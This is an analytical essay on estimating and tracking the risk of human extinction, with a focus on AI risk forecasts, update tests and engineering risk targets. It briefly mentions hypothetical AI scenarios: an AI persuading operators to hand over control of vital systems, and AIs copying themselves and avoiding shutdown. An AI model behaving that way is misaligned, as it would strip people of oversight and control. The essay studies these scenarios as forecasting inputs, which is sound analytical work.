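Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a set of past cases, or reference class, is always partly a matter of intuition. But if an insurer picked a different set of drivers, the estimate of accident risk might change by 20%, and it would still be good enough to set a premium. For AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI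 or lose control of it.

There is also no tested theory of AI risk like the one for asteroids. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Even if that assumption were right, it would not be evidence about whether people could control the system.

The remaining evidence is judgement. In the XPT, the two groups' median estimates of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 were 3% and 0.38%, but answers varied widely within each group.

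| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the experts' upper-quartile estimate is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate. This compares the more worried experts with the less worried superforecasters, and the two groups' medians are only eight times apart. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with an upper quartile 48 times their lower quartile.

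Narayanan and Kapoor think the two sides failed to converge because there was so little evidence to change anyone's mind. The forecasters' written explanations support this. Some imagined an AI that talks the operators of vital systems into handing over control, or one that cools the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone. Others thought AI might look for resources in space and leave us alone. All of these scenarios could happen, but nobody had a model for estimating their probabilities.

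The disagreement matters more when a government uses the forecasts to restrict what people may do, because it has to justify the restriction to them. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. The companies and researchers affected could fairly ask where the 3% came from, and "a group of experts felt that way" is a poor answer. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies or academics using such forecasts for their own purposes.

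The three factual premises mostly hold. Past cases do limit the estimates a little, since most technologies haven't threatened our survival, but we can't use them to determine whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. There is no tested theory of how people lose control of an AI. Opinions do vary widely, and because the groups talked for months, we can't explain the disagreement by saying that one side hadn't heard the other's arguments. The numbers therefore shouldn't persuade anybody who doesn't already trust the people who gave them, though none of this shows that the risk is small.

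### Doing without a number

Defenders of forecasting can reply, as with the minister's safeguard, that refusing to give a number leaves an unstated one in place. Suppose a safety measure would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction by AI. If we value each of eight billion lives at $1 million, and ignore future generations, extinction would be a loss of $8 quadrillion. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above

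$10 billion / (0.1 × $8 quadrillion) = 0.0000125,

or one in 80,000. If the minister rejects the measure as too expensive, her unstated number is below that, and the superforecasters' median is about 300 times higher.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because, with billions of lives at stake, it would let even a badly supported 1% justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of heaven outweighs everything else. The minister could also refuse for other reasons, such as doubting that the measure would work or thinking that she has no right to impose it. In those cases her refusal doesn't imply any particular estimate.

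But the reply does work against one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims, that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. This claim compares two risks, so making it requires at least a rough idea of how large each one is. A commenter under their essay asks how they can be confident about it if all such estimates are unreliable. They promise the argument in a later essay, so perhaps they have an answer, but it will also have to rest on judgement.

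Another commenter raises a more serious problem for the forecasters. To work out how much a measure would reduce the risk, a government needs to know the risk without it. This is easy for asteroids, because we can calculate the risk if nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because the danger comes from systems that people build, and companies already try to make their products do what customers want. A single figure for extinction by AI therefore combines the danger with the effect of efforts to prevent it. In my calculation for the minister, I assumed that the measure would remove a tenth of the risk, but I had no more evidence for that than there is for the risk estimate.

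The premise about justification is the weakest of the four. If governments could act only on risks with a reference class or a tested theory, they couldn't plan for nuclear escalation either, since only one war has involved nuclear weapons. Officials justify that planning with reasons that people can examine, such as how a false alarm might lead to a launch, and they could do the same for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a percentage alone doesn't justify a policy, but good reasons can, even when nobody can reliably estimate the risk.

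They also place the whole burden of proof on people who want restrictions, and so they set aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. This assumes that restricting AI imposes something on people but building it doesn't. A company that plans a nuclear power station has to prove that it's safe, because the neighbours would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Better forecasts wouldn't settle whether building advanced AI is more like publishing software or opening a power station, because that is a moral and political question.

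Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One commenter agrees but adds that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high. That is a harder test, and a government can't apply it without deciding how high the range goes.

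## Following an estimate over time

A government might want to know whether the danger is growing, even if nobody can say how high the range should go. A bathroom scale that reads five kilos too heavy will still show whether its owner is losing weight. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1%, 5% and 20%, and five years later they say 2%, 10% and 40%. They still disagree by a factor of twenty, but each thinks the danger has doubled, which is worrying no matter who is right.

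An inaccurate bathroom scale can still show a change in weight if its error stays the same, but a forecaster's error might change. Several forecasters might, for example, become more pessimistic after reading the same frightening book, even if the risk hasn't changed. A change in the estimates is also hard to interpret unless the event, the wording of the question, the panel of forecasters and the time horizon have stayed the same.

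### What has to stay the same

When comparing estimates over time, it's easy to accidentally compare probabilities of different events. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) note that P(doom) typically means the probability of human extinction this century, but that people also use it for the probability of extinction once "transformative" AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Suppose someone puts this conditional probability at 10% and thinks there's a 60% chance that such AI will arrive early enough for any resulting extinction to happen this century. Ignoring other causes, her probability of extinction this century is 6%. If rapid progress then makes her 90% sure that the AI will arrive in time, this figure rises to 9%, while the conditional probability stays at 10%. A newspaper could report a big increase or none, depending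 on which probability it asked her for each time.

Who is on the panel matters just as much. In October 2024, Samotsvety published its members' probabilities that various disasters would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. Six members gave a figure for AI: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The team combines answers by converting them to odds and taking the geometric mean, which gives 9.7%. Without the person who said 1%, the result would have been 14.8%, and without the person who said 40%, it would have been 7%. The estimate could therefore double between two surveys without anyone changing their mind, if the first left out the person who said 40% and the second left out the person who said 1%.

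One person's absence affects a large panel's estimate less than a small panel's, but a large panel's estimate can still shift if a whole type of person loses interest. Half of the experts in the XPT dropped out before the end. The simplest precaution is to report separate estimates for the people who answered both times. If the organisers want to improve the wording of a question, they can ask the same people both versions in the same round, so that readers can see how much of the change in the estimate comes from the wording.

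### Fixed and rolling horizons

Even if everything else stays the same, time passes. Ord's one in six covers the hundred years to 2120. Suppose he was right, that the hazard rate is constant, and that humanity reaches 2040 safely. The risk over the remaining 80 years is then

1 − (5/6)^(80/100) ≈ 13.6%.

The estimate has fallen by three percentage points only because less time is left before 2120. The world is just as dangerous as it was in 2020, so a politician who compared the two figures could wrongly take credit for making it safer.

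We can avoid this by using a rolling horizon, which always covers the same number of years from the date of the estimate. In 2040 the forecaster would give the risk up to 2140, and it would still be 16.7%.

A fixed end date is even more misleading if the danger is growing. Here is the constant risk beside the earlier example in which the yearly risk rises in a straight line from zero. (I've assumed that the line continues after 2120.)

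| Period covered | Constant risk, in 2020 | Constant risk, in 2040 | Rising risk, in 2020 | Rising risk, in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2120 | 16.7% | 13.6% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| The next 100 years | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 22.5% |
| The next 10 years | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.18% | 0.91% |

When the risk is rising, the estimate for the next ten years grows fivefold between 2020 and 2040, while the estimate for the period up to 2120 falls slightly. The ten-year horizon shows the change most clearly. But a forecaster who expects a new danger to appear in 30 years can't include it in a ten-year estimate, so it would be sensible to ask for a hundred-year estimate as well.

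Many existing estimates, including those from the XPT, run to a fixed date, usually 2100. We can still compare them if we first convert them into yearly rates. Suppose a forecaster gives 16.7% in 2020 and 15% in 2040, both for extinction by 2120. Her estimate has fallen, but it now covers 80 years instead of 100, so the yearly risk it implies has risen by about a tenth, from about 0.18% to 0.20%.

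### Four reasons for a change

An estimate can change because the danger has changed, making humanity more or less safe. It can also change while the danger stays the same, because time has passed, the forecaster has learned something, or somebody has changed the panel or the question.

An estimate of a risk can fall because the danger has shrunk or because people have learned more about it, and the two are easily confused. Ord distinguished them when he reviewed the risks in his table about four years after the book came out. He thought the risk from climate change had gone down for two reasons. First, the world's emissions were heading for a middling path rather than the worst one that climate scientists had considered, partly because people had acted to cut them, which made the world safer. Second, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming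 that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from between 1.5 and 4.5°C to between 2.5 and 4°C. This only showed that extreme warming had been less likely than scientists feared.

Someone who agrees with de Finetti that probabilities are only degrees of belief can still make this distinction. Both are changes of belief, but one is about something that has just happened and the other is about how the climate has worked all along.

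To separate learning from a change in the danger, we could ask forecasters to redo their old estimates. Suppose a forecaster gives engineered pandemics a 3% chance of destroying humanity's future over the hundred years from 2030, and in 2035 she gives 5% for the next hundred years. We then ask what she would have said in 2030 if she had understood the subject as well as she does now. If she answers 4.5%, then 1.5 percentage points of the increase come from learning and 0.5 from a change in the danger. Her answer would be rough, because people find it hard to ignore what has happened since. I haven't seen anyone do this for extinction estimates, though it would take only one extra question.

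### Revisions that nobody can predict

Suppose Anna puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10%, but expects to raise it to 12% next year, after an important study comes out. If she expects the study to justify 12%, she should say 12% now. Her current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Statisticians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

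An estimate can still be more likely to rise than to fall, or the reverse. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If he has a 50% chance of making one in each of the last three weeks, his chance of winning starts at one in eight. It doubles after each week without a gaffe, to one in four, then one in two, then certainty. But each week it was just as likely to drop to zero, so the average change is zero. If gaffes were rarer, his chance of winning would probably rise each week, but only by a little, and a gaffe would lower it by much more.

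Estimates of existential catastrophe work the same way in reverse. At Ord's constant rate, humanity has a 96.4% chance of reaching 2040 safely, in which case the risk up to 2120 falls to 13.6%. There is also a 3.6% chance that the catastrophe happens first, which takes the probability to 100%. The average is

0.964 × 13.6% + 0.036 × 100% ≈ 16.7%,

which is where it started. If the catastrophe is extinction, though, nobody will be around to write down the 100%, so any series of fixed-date estimates that people can read should drift downwards if there is no other news.

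The rule applies only to estimates of the same event. With a rolling horizon, the event changes slightly every year, because each new estimate drops a year at the start and adds one at the end. A forecaster who expects the danger to grow can therefore coherently predict that her rolling estimate will rise, as it does from 16.7% to 22.5% in the table.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In early 2025, the published probability that an asteroid would hit the Earth rose for weeks and then fell sharply. Astronomers in Chile had discovered the asteroid, 2024 YR4, on 27 December 2024, and automated systems soon found a small chance of an impact on 22 December 2032. At 40 to 90 metres wide, it could have badly damaged a local area but was no threat to humanity's survival. Here are some of NASA's estimates of the chance of impact, with the uncertainty in the asteroid's distance from the Earth on the possible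 impact date.

| Date in 2025 | Probability of impact | Uncertainty in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 1 in 730 | ± 9.6 million km |
| 22 January | 1 in 190 | ± 3.4 million km |
| 6 February | 1 in 43 | ± 0.82 million km |
| 18 February | 1 in 32 | ± 0.46 million km |

The last of these, 3.1%, was the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The European Space Agency's estimate peaked at 2.8% on the same day. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) reports that observations from a telescope in Chile halved it the next day, and by 25 February it was 0.001%. NASA later lowered its figure to 0.004%.

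The asteroid was on much the same path throughout January and February, and only astronomers' knowledge of the path changed. At first they could place it only somewhere in a very long region of space, of which the Earth took up a tiny part. As they ruled out more of the region, the Earth took up a larger share of what was left. Between 6 January and 18 February the uncertainty became 21 times smaller and the probability of impact about 23 times larger, so the shrinking region explains nearly all of the rise. When the region shrank again later in February, it no longer included the Earth.

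ESA had called the rise "an expected result" while it was happening. That is consistent with the rule that nobody can predict their own revisions. As the statistician Thomas Lumley (2025) explains, the average of all the possible later estimates has to stay the same, but more and more of them are zero as time passes, so the rest must be higher.

We can calculate how unusual this asteroid's climb was. An estimate of one in 730 can have at most a 32/730 chance, or 4.4%, of ever reaching one in 32, because otherwise the average of the possible later estimates would be higher than one in 730. So for each asteroid that climbs this far from one in 730, we'd expect more than 20 others that never get there. An asteroid that does reach one in 32 still has 31 chances in 32 of missing.

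An estimate of extinction risk can rise for a similar reason. Suppose someone thinks that a new technology will either fail or become powerful, and that it's dangerous only if it becomes powerful. Learning that it won't fail will raise her estimate, even though she always thought it would be this dangerous if it worked. The astronomers could expect a few more nights of observation to settle their question, but she can't expect hers to be settled that quickly.

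### How far an estimate should move

A forecaster whose estimates keep jumping up and down may be overreacting to the news. Augenblick and Rabin describe a way to test for this without knowing which estimates were correct or whether the event happened, which makes the test attractive for forecasts of extinction.

An estimate's movement over a period is the sum of the squares of its changes. Its uncertainty at any moment is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimate, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If a forecaster updates correctly, her expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty. So if she keeps changing her estimate, she should on average be moving closer to 0% or 100%.

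Suppose we toss two fair coins one after the other, and the event is that both land heads. Its probability starts at 25%.

| Result | Estimates | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Tails first | 25% → 0% | 0.0625 |

Half the time the first coin lands tails, so the average movement is 0.1875. The uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875, and ends at zero.

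The proof is short. If an estimate moves from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

Because *q* is on average equal to *p*, the right-hand side is on average zero.

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance. Her uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so she should expect 0.09 of total movement before the question is settled. If she switches between 10% and 15% every month, each change adds 0.05² = 0.0025, and the total reaches 0.09 after 36 months. Her estimate has then moved as much as she should have expected over the whole period, but it is back at 10% and she is no more certain than when she began.

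However, 0.09 is an average, so a forecaster who updates correctly can exceed it. Augenblick and Rabin show that if such a forecaster starts at 10%, the chance of total movement above 1.64 is at most 5%. At 0.0025 a month, it would take almost 55 years to reach 1.64. Augenblick and Rabin think limits like this are too loose, but the test is still weak when applied to one person's estimates on one question.

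The test becomes much stronger when we combine many independent questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only if the total movement is at least 3, which would take 1,200 of these monthly changes. Asking a hundred people about extinction every month for a year would produce that many, but the changes wouldn't be independent, because everyone would be reacting to the same news. It would be better to use the test to measure how jumpy each forecaster is on ordinary questions. Augenblick and Rabin looked at more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 political events from 2011 to 2014 and found about 20% too much movement on average. People who moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others, so we could give less weight to changes in such a person's extinction estimate.

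There is some reason to expect extinction estimates to move too much. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A typical month's news is weak evidence about whether humanity will survive the century. One of the Samotsvety forecasters admitted to going back and forth between 0.2% and 20% for AI killing a million people in a year. A single change of that size adds 0.039 to the total movement, but someone who started at 2%, ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher, should expect a total of only 0.02. The movement in NASA's estimates for 2024 YR4 adds up to less than 0.001. The average for an estimate that starts at one in 730 is 0.0014, so even that dramatic rise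 and fall involved less movement than usual.

The test can't identify a forecaster who moves too little on a single question. Someone who says 10% every year for thirty years passes, whether she is right to ignore the news or has stopped reading it. The test may also allow too much movement while the forecaster is alive. If extinction came without warning, her estimate would jump from 10% to 100%, a movement of 0.9² = 0.81. She gives this a 10% chance, so it accounts for 0.081 of the 0.09 she should expect. Most of the expected movement may therefore come from a jump that nobody would survive to record, which would make 0.09 too high for a living forecaster.

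### Deciding on updates in advance

We can learn more from a change in someone's estimate if she told us beforehand what would cause it. Suppose a forecaster gives a war between great powers before 2035 a 30% chance. Call this war *C*. She puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2120 at 20% if *C* happens and 6% if it doesn't. Her estimate now has to be

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 6% = 10.2%.

She has also committed herself to raising her estimate to 20% if war breaks out and lowering it to 6% if 2035 arrives without one, unless she learns something else in the meantime. If war breaks out and she says 12%, we can ask what else she has learned. That evidence would have to be nearly twice as likely in a world that is going to survive as in one that isn't, so she should be able to name it.

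These commitments also let us score her 30% in 2035, though nobody will ever score her 10.2%. They make it harder for her to explain away bad news afterward. She could still have misjudged how the war would affect humanity's chance of survival, and no outcome in 2035 would reveal that.

She can add more events to make a conditional tree. Suppose she adds *D*, the use of a nuclear weapon in war before 2045, and gives it a 50% chance if there has been a great-power war and a 10% chance if there hasn't.

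| War before 2035 | Nuclear weapon used before 2045 | Probability | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 30% |
| Yes | No | 15% | 10% |
| No | Yes | 7% | 24% |
| No | No | 63% | 4% |

The weighted average is still 10.2%. The tree also shows how she'd react to a war and a nuclear weapon together, which we couldn't tell from her reaction to each alone. In this example, a war without nuclear weapons eventually leaves her estimate at 10%, almost where it started.

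Each added event doubles the number of branches, so the difficulty is choosing events that matter. In August 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Conditional Trees*, a case study on AI risk that used experts' forecasts to make a tree as informative as possible.

### How little events by 2030 were expected to settle

The institute's earlier "adversarial collaboration" between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics shows how hard such events are to find. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the two sides spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 looking for questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

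The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but arguments weren't always the reason. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Those three thought more attention would make a disaster less likely, so their estimates fell at least partly because they believed the danger itself had fallen.

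One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments mostly didn't move the sceptics, but they said a demonstration would affect their views. The worried group would be somewhat less worried if several more years of progress didn't produce these abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

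The passage of time alone might narrow the gap between the two groups by more than the answer about METR is expected to. The estimates run to 2100, so if the worried group's 20% came from a constant yearly risk, seven safe years would lower it to 18.4%. Anyone who compares the groups again in 2030 will have to allow for this.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives two examples of how much a good question could tell a participant.

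| | Estimate now | Chance of the event | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participant | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The worried participant's event is good news and the sceptic's is bad news, so the two events must differ. This fits what the groups chose. The worried group's best questions were mostly about research into making AI systems do what people want, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. On Augenblick and Rabin's measure, the worried participant would expect her question to remove about 5% of her uncertainty, and the sceptic would expect his to remove about 1.4%.

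Even people who chose their questions carefully expected most of their uncertainty to remain in 2030. Some of this was unavoidable because, as the institute points out, the two groups would probably disagree less already if one near-term question could settle most of their disagreement. But several questions together might settle more than the best one alone. The study couldn't measure how much more, because it collected no estimates of how the answers were related. A conditional tree would provide that information.

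The participants also thought it would be very informative to see whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. They may have meant that if people they trusted changed their minds, there must be good evidence. But if everyone on a panel is waiting to see whether the others change their minds, one person's mistake can spread, and the median will move as if many people had found the same evidence separately.

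The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. For a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low wellbeing, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The worried group put most of the risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly. If the sceptics repeatedly estimated the risk over the following hundred years, their estimates might therefore rise over the coming centuries even if their views hadn't changed.

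### The series that exist

Forecasters on the website Metaculus can update their estimates whenever they like, so the site comes closest to providing a continuous record. At one point, forecasters on its most active extinction question put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 0.3%. A separate set of questions, about disasters that kill more than 95% of people, implied a 12.2% chance of such a disaster by 2100 when the site combined everyone's forecasts in the usual way, and 3.7% when it used its own adjusted forecast. The lower death toll explains some of the gap between 0.3% and 12.2%, but the difference between 12.2% and 3.7% is due entirely to how the forecasts were combined. Anyone can join or leave, and one forecaster thought that a single comment had moved the estimate by around 10%. A small change in the Metaculus figure therefore isn't good evidence that the danger has changed.

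Samotsvety's ten-year forecasts would make a useful series if the team repeated them every year, because the ten-year window would move forward each time and people could check many of the answers. The October 2024 figures were 10% for AI, 22% for a natural pandemic and 21% for "the unexpected". These figures concern a million deaths in a year, so they can't be added to a series about extinction. "The unexpected" covers anything not on the list, so its meaning would change whenever the team added a hazard. The report also gives two figures for war, 23% in the summary table and 25% in the discussion, so someone who copied one this year and the other next year would record a change that never happened.

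Ord didn't give new numbers in his review. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen, given Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the likelihood of a new arms race, and that the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. In the comments, after a reader pointed out that scientists now expect worse damage from a given amount of warming, he accepted that "mixed" might be a better word for climate change too. He said he hadn't updated the table because he had mostly rounded the numbers to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had moved that far. On that scale, the risk from nuclear war would have to more than triple before his estimate changed from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The table is therefore too coarse to track most changes, and his verbal judgements of direction are more informative.

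The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same group of experts repeatedly. This handles the problem of a changing panel better than Metaculus does, as long as the experts keep answering. But the panel is about AI, so we can't use it to tell whether the total danger from all causes is rising.

The Doomsday Clock is older and more famous than any of these. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* first showed it at seven minutes to midnight in 1947, moved it back to 17 minutes in 1991 as the Cold War ended, and has kept it at less than 90 seconds since January 2025. A move of the hands shows that a group of experts is more or less worried than before, but the time on the clock isn't a probability. It covers no set period, and nobody has defined midnight precisely enough to say what would count as reaching it. Moving from 17 minutes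 to 90 seconds therefore doesn't mean that the danger is eleven times as great. The clock also covers more than it did originally, because the *Bulletin* added climate change to nuclear weapons in 2007. If each expert also wrote down a probability for the next ten years every January, we could measure how much their level of worry had changed.

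## Estimates as targets for reducing risk

To reduce the risk of human extinction, a government needs a target, which is a decision about how low the risk should be. Experts' forecasts can't set that target, even if they reliably record how worried the experts are, because a forecast only estimates what will probably happen, including whatever people will probably do to prevent extinction.

Ord's estimate of one in six is a forecast, because he expects people to reduce the risk from about one in three. A government could see his estimate and leave that work to others. If every government did this, the risk would be about one in three.

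### Forecasts that prompt prevention

Suppose an engineer warns that a dam has a 30% chance of failing this winter unless the town repairs it. The town repairs it, and the dam holds. This doesn't show whether her warning was right or wrong, because it was about an unrepaired dam. But a bad engineer could use the same excuse after every false alarm. She can guard against this by saying beforehand which repairs she means and how much they would lower the risk. If the town made no repairs and the dam still held for ten winters, we'd have good reason to doubt her estimate, since a dam with a 30% chance of failing each winter has less than a 3% chance of lasting that long.

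A forecast that allows for people's reactions is harder to get right. Suppose the risk of some disaster is 30% if nobody worries about it, and people are frightened into removing half a percentage point of risk for every point a forecaster announces. If she announces 30%, the risk falls to 15% and her forecast is too high. To be right, she has to announce 20%, because people then remove ten points and the risk falls to 20%.

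Sometimes no single forecast can stay accurate once it is published. Suppose the government acts only if the forecast is above 10%, and its action would cut the risk from 25% to 2%. Any forecast above 10% will be wrong because the government will act and the risk will fall to 2%, and any forecast of 10% or less will be wrong because the government won't act and the risk will stay at 25%. But the forecaster can still say that the risk is 25% without the action and 2% with it, which is correct whatever the government does.

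A target therefore needs conditional estimates, which are probabilities given that people do or don't take some measure. The effect of the measure is

P(catastrophe with the measure) − P(catastrophe without it),

which here is 2% − 25%, a reduction of 23 percentage points.

The wording of the question matters because governments often take drastic measures when they are frightened. Someone who hears that the world has banned a type of research might suspect that a terrible danger has been discovered and raise her estimate, even if she thinks the ban makes everyone safer. To measure only the effect of the ban, we could ask what the risk would be with and without it if a coin toss decided whether to impose it.

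### What a measure is worth

Hardly any real measure would lower the risk by 23 percentage points, so people who compare small reductions use basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or a probability of 0.0001. Lowering a risk from 5% to 4.99% is a reduction of one basis point.

Suppose Priya and Tom advise a foundation on a single hazard. Priya puts its risk at 16.7% and Tom puts it at 0.5%. They agree about how large a share of the hazard each of three measures would remove. (I've made up the costs.)

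| Measure | Cost | Share of the hazard removed | Priya's estimate | Priya's cost per basis point | Tom's estimate | Tom's cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | 1% | 16.7 basis points | $6 million | 0.5 basis points | $200 million |
| B | $600 million | 3% | 50 basis points | $12 million | 1.5 basis points | $400 million |
| C | $20 million | 0.5% | 8.3 basis points | $2.4 million | 0.25 basis points | $80 million |

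Both think C is the best value and B the worst, but Priya thinks each measure is worth 33 times as much as Tom does. If the foundation can buy a basis point elsewhere for $100 million, Priya would pay for all three measures and Tom only for C.

Their disagreement matters less when more money is available. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth $800 billion, and both would pay for everything in the table.

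### Errors that cancel

Priya and Tom can agree on the ranking because any mistake in estimating the hazard multiplies the value of all three measures by the same factor. If the true risk is 1.67%, Priya has overestimated every benefit tenfold, but C still costs less per basis point than A.

If a forecaster misjudges the risk by the same amount with and without a measure, the error cancels when we subtract one estimate from the other. For example, if she gives 10% without the measure and 9% with it, and the true figures are 4% and 3%, both estimates are six percentage points too high, but she is still right that the measure reduces the risk by one point.

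Neither kind of cancelling helps if the forecaster is wrong about what the measure does. A forecaster may be right about the risk without a safeguard but expect the safeguard to work when in practice nobody will switch it on. Their estimate of the risk with the safeguard will then be too low. I only assumed that Priya and Tom agreed that A removes 1% of the hazard.

Errors also matter when we compare measures against different hazards. Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten, or 1,000 basis points, and the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30, or about 333. On his figures, removing 1% of the risk from AI lowers risk by ten basis points, and removing 2% of the risk from pandemics lowers it by 6.7. But he warns that each figure could be off by a factor of three. If only his figure for AI is three times too high, the measure against AI lowers risk by just 3.3 basis points, less than the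 measure against pandemics.

### How engineers set targets

For decades, engineers have set numerical targets for the probability of rare disasters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. American regulators aim to keep the probability of serious damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year.

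Nobody can confirm these numbers by testing before use. Under the rule we applied earlier to humanity's long survival, it would take three billion flight-hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to fly that many hours. To confirm the reactor goal, a single reactor would have to run for 30,000 years without a failure.

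So engineers divide the target into parts that they can test. Aviation regulators derived their figure this way. About one flight-hour in a million ended in a serious accident, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one system-caused accident per ten million flight-hours. They assumed that an airliner had about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each a hundredth of that total, or one per billion flight-hours.

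Designers then divide each of these failures further. Suppose an aircraft can't be steered without hydraulic power, and it has three separate hydraulic systems. If each fails once in 1,000 hours, which engineers can measure, the probability that all three fail in the same hour is

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = one in a billion.

Multiplying the failure rates is only correct if the failures are independent. In 1989, part of an engine broke up on a DC-10 over Iowa, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The crew steered with the remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, but 112 people died. Multiplying the three systems' failure rates would not have revealed this risk, so designers also have to look for single events that could disable every backup.

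Reactor designers do something similar. For example, they might estimate that a plant will lose outside electricity once in 20 years, that its backup generators will then fail one time in 1,000, and that the crew will then fail to restore cooling one time in ten. Multiplying these illustrative figures gives a one in 200,000 chance per year that all three will happen. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside electricity and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators.

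The world's nuclear power stations have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, so if they had met the goal of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years, we'd expect about two damaged cores. The three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, damaged five, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima. That is one accident in about 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged core in 4,000.

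Both rates are worse than the goal, but not by enough to show that the industry has missed it. If the true rate exactly matched the goal, there would be about a one in three chance of at least three accidents. The chance of at least five damaged cores would be only about 5%, but this calculation treats the three at Fukushima as independent, which they weren't. Many of the reactors were also built before the goal was set. Even after 20,000 reactor-years and several disasters, it's hard to tell whether the industry has met its goal.

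### What carries over to extinction

We can divide some extinction risks in the same way. For example, researchers split the danger from modified flu viruses into the chance of a laboratory infection and the chance that it would spread. Laboratories can record how often workers get infected, so a government could set a target for that step and check it every year. No such record exists for the chance that a pandemic would leave no survivors, and people may disagree about that chance most.

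Asteroids are a better case. In 1998, NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years, and it reached that goal a little late. Astronomers could count the asteroids they had found and estimate how many remained, so people could see real progress without agreeing on the probability of extinction.

Another way to avoid the disagreement is to set the target as a proportion. Engineers grade emergency systems by how often they fail when needed. According to a table in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a system in the lowest grade fails between one time in 10 and one time in 100, so it cuts the risk by a factor of 10 to 100. A system in the highest grade cuts it by a factor of at least 10,000. Priya and Tom could likewise agree to cut the hazard tenfold, even though their estimates of it would then be 1.67% and 0.05%.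 But engineers can test an emergency shutdown system by setting it off repeatedly, which we can't do with a safeguard against a catastrophe that has never happened.

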